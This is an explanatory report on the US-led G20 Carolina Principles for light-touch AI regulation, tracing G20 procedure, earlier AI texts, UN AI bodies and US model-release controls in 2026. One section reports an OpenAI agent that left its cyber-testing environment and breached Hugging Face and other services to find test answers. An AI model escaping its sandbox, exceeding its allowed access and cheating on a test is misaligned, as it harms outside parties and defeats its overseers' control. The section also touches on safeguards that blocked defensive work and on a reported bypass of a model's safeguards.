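# The US push for a light-touch AI regulation agreement in the G20

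## The G20 and what its agreements can do

The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies are a non-binding agreement among governments on how to promote and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Ministers of the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies, adopted them by consensus on 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The United States, which holds the G20 presidency this year, initiated the agreement. In late August, Rozen reported for Reuters, a White House official said the US would ask the other members to back a lighter approach to AI and set up no new regulatory organisations for it. The ministers adopted a milder text, which favours applying existing rules field by field and contains no clause against new regulators. G20 leaders are to consider formally adopting it at their summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *US strikes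 light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star.

### How a G20 text comes about

The G20 has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to make law. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and national leaders started meeting in the same format during the financial crisis of 2008. Its member countries are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union is also a member, and the African Union joined in 2023, according to IRIA's *G20 Highlights*. The countries a G20 host can bring together account for about 85 per cent of world output, according to Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025), and this economic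 weight is the main reason the group's agreements attract attention.

Because the G20 has no staff, the member holding the presidency does the work. For one year, that government sets the agenda, chairs the meetings, circulates the drafts and sends the invitations. The US took over from South Africa on 1 December 2025 and will hand over to the UK. By custom, the previous, present and next hosts form a "troika" that keeps some continuity between years. South Asian Herald's *US Hosts First G20 Sherpa Meeting in Washington* reported that the US named new technologies and limits on regulatory burdens among its priorities at the first meeting of its presidency, in December 2025. Since the US also controlled the agenda, a text against heavy regulation of technology was likely from the start, well before the White House official spoke in August.

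Two sets of people prepare what leaders sign. Finance ministries and central banks run the finance track. Sherpas, the personal representatives who negotiate for each leader during the year, handle nearly everything else with working groups of officials. Earlier presidencies kept many working groups, on subjects like health, education and development. The US appears to have merged them into four, on trade, on growth and deregulation, on energy, and on innovation, according to Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. It also recognised only one of the outside "engagement groups" that normally submit proposals, the one for business. Think tanks have continued their own group informally, with no US official assigned to receive their advice.

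The Carolina Principles started in the Innovation Working Group, whose task was to identify policy principles that promote innovation in AI and other emerging technologies. *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House official who co-hosted the ministers' meeting, said in his opening speech that the group had finished the text within a few months. Ministers formally adopted it on 2 September, but most of the bargaining seems to have been over before they met. Kratsios told reporters on 1 September that China had signed, according to Rozen and Whittington. Adoption by ministers turns a draft agreed by officials into a position for which a member of the government answers. Leaders can then give it more weight by endorsing it in their own declaration, as they did with the G20 AI Principles in 2019, or they can mention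 it in passing or leave it out.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Department of Commerce hosted the Innovation Ministerial, the meeting of ministers responsible for technology and commerce, on 1 and 2 September. An advisory of 14 August gave the venue as the Carolina Inn in Chapel Hill (US Department of Commerce, 2026). OSTP, which Kratsios directs, advises the president and coordinates policy but does not regulate. The Department of Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, is much larger, and its work includes export controls and technical standards. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described tensions between the two behind the scenes of the meeting.

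### Consensus, and who counts towards it

The G20 adopts a text without a vote, when no participating delegation objects to it. Any of these delegations can therefore block a sentence, and the wording tends to move towards what the least willing government will accept. If the delegations still cannot agree, the host may publish a chair's statement, which records the host's view of the discussion and commits nobody else.

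G20 ministers fail to agree on a joint statement often enough that an agreed text is notable. Finance ministers produced no joint statement when they met in Washington in April 2026, after the US and Israeli attack on Iran, and the US Treasury issued a chair's statement. G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) lists another chair's statement from the trade ministers' meeting in Milwaukee, alongside ministers' statements on narrower subjects. The research and innovation ministers' meeting in South Africa in September 2025 also ended with a chair's text, the G20's *Research and Innovation Working Group Chair's Summary* (2025). These examples support Lutnick's remark, in the US Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), that consensus in the G20 "is no small feat", although he was praising a meeting he hosted.

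He also said that "we had all 20 countries agree" (IANS, 2026). This cannot be literally right, because the G20 has 21 members and only 19 of them are countries. He was probably leaving out South Africa, which the US did not invite to G20 meetings during the US presidency. That leaves 18 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The list of participants at the first sherpa meeting matches this count, with 19 members besides the American host, and Poland as a guest. Other combinations also add up to 20, such as 18 countries, Poland and the European Union, but a guest has no part in a consensus of members.

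The claim is plausible even without a full list of the delegations in Chapel Hill, though the evidence is better for some members than for others. China sent its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun. Its vice-minister of commerce also held talks there with the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Axios (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission attended, as did representatives of Germany, France and Italy. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported that Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, was also there. Including the United States as host, these accounts cover nine members.

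Canada, India and South Korea were announced beforehand as attending, with India and South Korea named in Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*. The British government published the G20 (2026) statement two days after the meeting and described it as agreed by the ministers who had met in North Carolina. The evidence that the other seven (Argentina, Australia, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the African Union) took part in the agreement is more general. Yicai reported that ministers of the members and guest countries attended, and Lutnick gave his own count. None of this contradicts the figure of 20.

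Different totals in the press come from different ways of counting. ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026) reported that leaders from 19 countries were expected, the number of formal member countries, including South Africa. The Commerce Department's advisory gave the figure as "over 20 countries", which makes sense if guests are included.

South Africa remains a member of the G20, which has no procedure for expelling members, and France has publicly called it "a full-fledged member of the G20". But the host controls invitations and accreditation. In April 2026 South Africa's finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, was in Washington with a delegation but could not get accreditation for the G20 finance meeting; he called the year "a holiday from the G20". The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported on 30 October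 that the US list for Miami omits South Africa and adds Poland. The dispute has no visible connection to AI. President Trump's government has accused South Africa of allowing a genocide of white farmers, a claim that Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) calls baseless. It has also accused the country of supporting Hamas and growing close to Iran.

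It is less clear how South Africa's exclusion affects the idea of consensus. A year earlier the positions were reversed, when the US boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg and the others adopted a declaration without it. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, took this to show that a state that removes itself from the process gains no veto. That seems fair when a government stays away by choice, but South Africa was excluded. If a host can exclude a member and still announce a consensus, then in principle it can get one by leaving out whoever would object. Sidiropoulos saw the ban as a precedent for later presidencies, and so does the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?*. Both ministerial texts from Chapel Hill avoid the problem by opening with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which covers only those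 present.

Other customs have proved just as easy to drop. The host is not inviting the heads of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to Miami, according to ifeng's commentary *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”？* (2026), which notes that their attendance was only an informal practice.

### What "non-binding" means

A treaty normally needs ratification, and a government that breaks it may face a court case, arbitration or at least a formal complaint. The Carolina Principles are a political commitment that needs no ratification and sets no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) introduces each list of measures with the words "We aim to", and its preamble calls for members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty". Kratsios told the ministers that adopting the principles did not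 mean harmonising their legal systems or standardising their regulators.

Governments spend months negotiating such a document partly because later agreements reuse its language. Presidencies have traditionally built on the results of earlier ones, and reusing an old sentence spares negotiators an argument over a new one. The six-part statement that ministers adopted with the principles (G20, 2026) still acknowledges the AI principles of 2019. Ministers also know that others will quote them. A company opposing a bill at home can point to what its own government accepted abroad, and so can a foreign government in a trade dispute. The Star noted that the US has used tariffs and other measures to press the European Union to ease its digital rules. If the EU had agreed to a sentence against new AI regulators, American negotiators could have quoted it when pressing for those changes.

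This is why negotiators labour over small words. One of the principles is to apply existing sector-specific rules to emerging technologies, "where appropriate". Those two words let a government that has passed a general AI law sign the agreement and keep its law without endorsing a criticism of it, because the government decides what is appropriate. But such phrases leave little for anyone to comply with, and news reports tend to omit them. Jiji Press reported that ministers had called on countries to refrain from regulation that would hinder innovation, and The Star presented the outcome as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley.

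Sidiropoulos gives grounds for scepticism. A review of the G20 that South Africa led in 2025 found that members did not keep enough of their promises, except in an immediate crisis. She thinks most scholars would want the group to spend less effort on language and more on concrete agreements in other institutions. If this sceptical view is right, one should expect at most that people will cite a text like the Carolina Principles, and that it will help some officials who already wanted lighter rules make their case.

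### Ways of regulating AI

The American request concerns whether governments should regulate AI through one general law, perhaps with a new agency to enforce it, or through the regulators they already have. The best-known general law is the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk that a system poses. Under the other approach, called sector-specific regulation, the medicines authority judges diagnostic software and the aviation authority judges an automated cockpit. Its supporters argue, as the ministers do in the Carolina Principles, that such regulators have "domain expertise, enforcement tools, and contextual understanding of risks". But some AI systems belong to no sector. The same chatbot may explain a prescription, draft a contract and find a flaw in a computer network, and no single existing authority has the job of examining it before all those uses begin. Most governments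 combine the two approaches.

A parliament can pass a general law without creating a new agency by giving enforcement to existing offices. The White House official's request was about agencies. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* presents this as the shrewd part of the request, because Washington was asking other countries not to create bodies that could write rules, without proposing any rules of its own.

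Light-touch regulation here means relying on existing law and voluntary measures, and adding new rules only where someone has shown a gap. It does not mean having no rules. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* quotes Kratsios as saying that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation". Supporters often favour the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules. For example, a health regulator might let a few hospitals use a diagnostic program before full approval, on condition that doctors check each result and the company hands over its data. The trial shows the regulator what the rules should be and the company whether the product works. The EU AI Act also provides for sandboxes, so they are not unique to the light-touch approach.

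Two kinds of AI model make these choices harder. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. OpenAI's Astra, still unreleased in September 2026, was a clear example. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks as "critical" and that the US government had examined the model under a voluntary scheme for pre-release review. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public. Some frontier models may also be open-weight, but many open-weight models are far less capable. Open weights matter to regulators because a company can restrict or withdraw a model after release if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if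 other people have copies of the parameters.

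## From the 2019 G20 AI Principles to the US presidency of 2026

The G20 first agreed on principles for AI seven years before the meeting in Chapel Hill. Trade and digital ministers adopted them in Tsukuba, Japan, at a meeting on 8 and 9 June 2019, with the support of the first Trump administration. The principles drew on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies that had adopted its own AI principles on 22 May, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). China, India, Russia and several other G20 members are outside the OECD, so a text from a fairly like-minded group gained much more varied supporters in less than three weeks.

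### What ministers agreed in 2019

The first half of the G20 (2019) text sets out five values: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Most of the text under these headings concerns "AI actors", roughly the organisations and people who build or operate AI systems. For example, under the principles, a bank that uses an AI system to refuse someone a loan should tell the applicant about the system and explain in plain terms what led to the decision, so that the applicant can challenge it. Those responsible for the system should also keep its data and design decisions traceable, and manage risks to privacy, safety and fairness for as long as it is in use.

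The second half contains five recommendations for governments: to invest in research, support shared data and infrastructure, adapt their policies, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. The policy recommendation is the closest to what Washington wanted in 2026. Under it, governments should consider controlled environments for testing AI systems, the idea behind a regulatory sandbox, and should "review and adapt" their rules to encourage innovation and competition.

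The G20 gave the two halves different standing. It "supports" the values, which concern what companies ought to do, but only "takes note of" the requests, which concern what governments might do. Diplomats use "takes note of" to acknowledge a text without committing to it. The following year, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 digital ministers supported both halves, and each promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities".

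In 2019, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all accepted a sentence saying that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China and Germany probably understood those words differently, but the principles are non-binding, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* points out, so each government could use its own interpretation. This makes it less surprising that China and the European Union could both accept the Carolina Principles, since they had already agreed on an AI text whose language looked considerably more awkward for China.

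### The G20 declarations of 2023 to 2025

Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, all emerging economies, then held the presidency one after another. In those years the concerns of developing countries became a normal part of the G20's work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the G20's language on AI also shifted toward those concerns.

In their 2023 New Delhi declaration, G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI that would maximise its benefits while taking account of its risks. They also called for further discussion of international AI governance. The promise about innovation would have fitted into the American draft of 2026, but the call to discuss international governance would not.

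The G20's work on AI became more closely linked to the United Nations under Brazil's presidency. In September 2024 the G20 (2024) digital ministers wrote that their discussions had provided "valuable insights" for UN talks on a Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted later that month. In November, G20 leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro acknowledged the UN's role in international cooperation on AI. A year later in Johannesburg, with the US absent, leaders welcomed an "AI for Africa" initiative, meant to widen access to computing power, data and skills. By the time the US took over the presidency, the G20 was treating AI largely as a development issue and looking to the UN to help address it.

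### Paris and the UN

The second Trump administration set out its position on AI diplomacy at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Governments and AI companies had held earlier summits in Britain in 2023, which focused on severe risks, and in South Korea in 2024. In Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The US and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China, France, India and dozens of others signed.

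At the UN the American position took longer to harden. The Global Digital Compact had called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly established both on 26 August 2025 in a resolution that its record lists as adopted without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the United States demanded a vote at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, but for whatever reason did not.

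American officials have described the two bodies as a threat. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses, and produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for example, that a common safety test misses certain dangerous behaviour in models, but it could not instruct governments to require a better test.

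The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alongside existing UN events and open to governments and other interested parties. Its agenda includes safety, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of different countries' rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary.

A month after the resolution, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also rejected its "global governance". The Dialogue had its ceremonial launch the next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center noted a change from the earlier US tone. In March 2024, under President Biden, the US had led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on safe,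 secure and trustworthy AI, which the 2025 resolution cites. Later in 2025, the US government told the UN's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

When the names of the 40 experts came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the US demanded a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

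Neither body can make rules, so the charge that they regulate AI does not match their mandate. A more reasonable American worry is that the talks could lead to global governance of AI. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. A government that wants no global governance of AI therefore has some reason to object while the process is still limited to discussion. Despite the US objection, the first full Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that "Innovation needs guardrails", as Gizmodo reported.

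### New Delhi

About a week after the vote on the panel, India hosted the next AI summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. He welcomed the summits' change of theme from safety to "action" and then "impact", but thought it might be only cosmetic, and he accused the UN Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

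He argued that policies built around speculative risks protect established companies by inhibiting competition, and keep poorer countries out of the AI economy. He therefore thought that rules should serve the needs of particular people, and that each country should make its own. He also accepted that people will not adopt a technology they distrust, and that companies will not invest in using it if they cannot tell what the rules will be. He wanted some regulation for both reasons, and thought that rules for particular uses and sectors, developed from existing ones, worked best. He had told Fox News much the same in December 2025, at a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Montréal, where he called for "smart, sector-specific regulations". The main regulatory idea of the Carolina Principles was therefore American policy well before the drafting ended.

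Kratsios then defined AI sovereignty as rapidly adopting the best available technology while a country's own companies catch up. By the best available he meant American, and he announced several programmes to finance and support exports. The US executive order on AI exports, issued in July 2025, aims for worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and "governance models", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. But if AI governance has to be local, it is not obvious why other countries should import an American model. The administration would presumably answer that they are free to choose.

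The US then endorsed the summit's declaration, after refusing to endorse the one in Paris. The AI Impact Summit (2026) text was easy for Washington to accept. Its signatories recognise "industry-led voluntary measures", promise to respect national sovereignty and mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guides. It supports "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but does not use the word "safety". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took the American signature as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

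The list of endorsers that India posted has 89 entries, including 17 of the G20's 21 members. China, Russia and the European Union are among the 17. Argentina, South Africa, Türkiye and the African Union are missing. More than six months before Chapel Hill, most of the governments that would have to agree there had already joined the US in a voluntary text on AI that stressed adoption and sovereignty. This gave the American negotiators a fair idea of what the others would sign.

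### The US takes over the G20

By then the US presidency of the G20 had begun. On 1 December 2025 the US State Department's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) announced three priorities: prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens", affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025) that South Africa had built its working groups around climate change, diversity and aid, had "routinely ignored U.S. objections to consensus communiques", and had blocked American contributions to the negotiations. He gave these as grounds for excluding South Africa from the year's meetings.

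The US sharply cut the programme, planning four working groups, whereas South Africa's presidency had run twenty-two working groups and three task forces, by the Carnegie Endowment's count. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing alongside Sidiropoulos, listed climate change, debt, development, inequality and sustainability as the topics the US had dropped. Debt was not entirely dropped, since the US government's *Working Groups* page includes debt transparency and restructuring in the finance agenda, under the heading "Growth and Deregulation".

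Lindsay conceded that the administration might be right that the G20 has to return to core economic questions to stay relevant. Sidiropoulos objected that the narrower agenda ignores how global financial rules hold back investment in poorer countries, and expected it to increase inequality. Their disagreement is also relevant to AI. If many governments worry mainly about access to computing power and skills, then a programme about regulatory burdens starts from a problem faced by countries that already have an AI industry or expect to have one soon.

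The Innovation Working Group's instructions determined much of the outcome. Its members were to look for shared principles that "foster sovereign policy frameworks to promote innovation", and for ways to "strengthen public support for these technologies". The instructions did not include considering which risks might need joint action. In their September statement, G20 ministers aim to build their "own sovereign policy frameworks" informed by the Carolina Principles, wording close to that of the instructions.

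### From declining texts to writing one

Refusing to sign had achieved little for Washington. The Paris statement, the Johannesburg declaration and the UN panel all went ahead anyway, and by staying out the US lost influence over what the others agreed. The G20 presidency gave it a way to regain that influence, because the other members would have to argue against an American draft line by line. It also let the US promote an alternative to the UN's approach in a forum with no staff who could take the work further than Washington wanted. This explanation is inferred mostly from the order of events. American officials say that innovation needs these principles, and they may well mean it, but that does not explain why they began to seek an international text after a year of rejecting such texts.

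There is a good case that the Carolina Principles continue earlier policy. The 2019 text already encouraged governments to fund research, test AI under controlled conditions, adapt old rules and train workers, and the Carolina Principles include all of these. Ministers in Chapel Hill also acknowledged the G20 AI Principles. Trump was president both times, and Kratsios already worked on technology policy in the White House in 2019. American diplomacy was also more consistent than the contrast between Paris and New Delhi suggests. The administration kept rejecting international authority over AI, and accepted a voluntary text once one left decisions to each country. The Carolina Principles also leave decisions to each country, with a clause on national sovereignty that still allows for "engagement in international discussions".

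The case that the G20's position has changed rests on what it expects of companies. In 2019, ministers wanted those who build and run AI systems to explain decisions, keep records, manage risks and answer for the results. The 2026 G20 text sets aims only for governments. It mentions "fundamental freedoms" but not human rights, and "accountability" appears once, in a passage about research grants. The 2019 principles call for trustworthy AI because AI can harm people, while the 2026 text presents trust mainly as a condition for wider adoption. Under the 2026 text, governments should also limit new regulation to matters that existing law cannot adequately address, a limit absent from the 2019 principles.

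Both readings seem partly right. The requests to governments changed fairly little, apart from the new limit on regulation, and American policy changed less than American tactics. The G20's own work changed more, moving from expectations about how AI developers should behave to aims for helping them. No one has withdrawn the 2019 principles, so the old expectations still formally stand, and a government that wants to regulate AI can cite them.

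## AI incidents and US government controls in the summer of 2026

The US made its request to the G20 at the end of a summer in which it had begun to intervene in the release of AI models. The change started in April 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos and argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (Fortune, 2026) reported that by early May the administration was considering policies much like those it had criticised under President Biden. Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had required companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government.

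### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out a long task with little human help, had broken into its systems. The company had reported the breach to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks with some of their usual restrictions removed, and the agent left its test environment to look for the answers to the test.

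The exact dates are in dispute. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Reuters dated the intrusion to 11 to 13 July and reported that OpenAI took several more days to link it to its own agent. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. Hugging Face saw no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download, Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Tampering would have been much worse because a corrupted model could have spread to many other organisations. At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had also accessed four other public services, as Abdullahi reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit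 More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

Both companies were conciliatory in public. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, believed there had been "no malicious intent" and praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. But he also concluded from the incident that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 25 July he asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and provide computing power worth $100 million for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and argued models with such skills could also help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

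Hugging Face's experience partly supports OpenAI's argument, because AI helped it detect the intrusion and reconstruct what happened. But when its staff first tried to use frontier models for the analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A government that required stricter safeguards on every model might therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

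In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue", which many headlines had used for the agent. He said the agent did what OpenAI had asked, and cheated to do so. This seems the better description, and it makes the incident more awkward for light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law. The main US computer fraud statute largely punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to do that, the statute fits the case badly. Rules about model releases may not fit either, because the harm came from a company's internal test. A supporter of light-touch regulation could agree and argue that this gap justifies a new rule.

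### Warnings from the UN panel and the Financial Stability Board

The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose appointment the US had voted against in February, published its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in the UN (2026) announcement that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt." He added that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users. That claim is weaker than it sounds, since science can seldom guarantee that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe.

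The panel's point about timing is harder to answer. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, described this as a growing dilemma for policymakers. It directly affects the American position, because a government that adds rules only where someone has shown a gap has to wait for that evidence. But as The Next Web noted, institutions built now would reflect a technology that nobody understands well, and governments would be slow to correct them. Whether to wait or act early depends mainly on how bad the first serious failure would be and whether governments could recover from it. They would have time to learn from a faulty diagnostic program in a few hospitals, but might not if a model let attackers shut down many banks at once.

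Andrew Bailey was concerned about banks. He is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. He wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, which overlapped with the Innovation Ministerial in the same state. According to the FSB's summary (2026), he warned that frontier models might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across whole markets. He urged authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis". According to Seers of Reuters, he also wrote that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

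The Next Web reported that Bailey had called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* quotes him as calling the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He may have been comparing it only with other effects of AI, since he also warned in the same letter of a disorderly fall in markets, fragile government debt and weaknesses in private credit. He did not ask for new regulators. A finance minister could therefore agree with him in Asheville while a colleague agreed with the Americans in Chapel Hill, provided that existing authorities were able to oversee the release of models, but Bailey thought that in many countries they were not.

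### Pre-release review and the June restriction

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of AI models before their release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. An operator of critical infrastructure, for instance, might use the model to find and repair flaws in its network before the model is available to the public.

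A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed mandatory controls on a single company, Anthropic. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to keep users away from its most dangerous capabilities. A letter from the department, signed by Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners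 from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could also find them. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts, which was more formal regulation than the administration was willing to propose.

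Some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". That history makes the suspicion reasonable, but it does not explain the government's treatment of OpenAI. At the government's request, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The broad launch followed after the administration approved it in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials seem to have been worried about the cyber capabilities of AI models generally, whatever they felt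 about Anthropic.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he told Anthropic that it "no longer required" a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The order had cut off close European allies as completely as it had China. The Star noted in September that no lasting US restriction stopped American developers from serving even Chinese customers.

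The order's legal basis was new in two respects, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was generally not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

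The administration finished the details of the voluntary review by its deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the companies that attended a White House meeting about the finished version agreed to it, but other developers could not find out which models it covered.

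Some of the contents leaked. The review applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30 days, it limits employees' access to the model, and it calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their finished form, so the review would probably not catch a failure like OpenAI's, which happened during testing. The review also excludes open-weight models, even though no one can withdraw them after release. The administration may have had little choice, since a voluntary American review gives it no leverage over Chinese developers.

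### The proposal for a self-regulatory body

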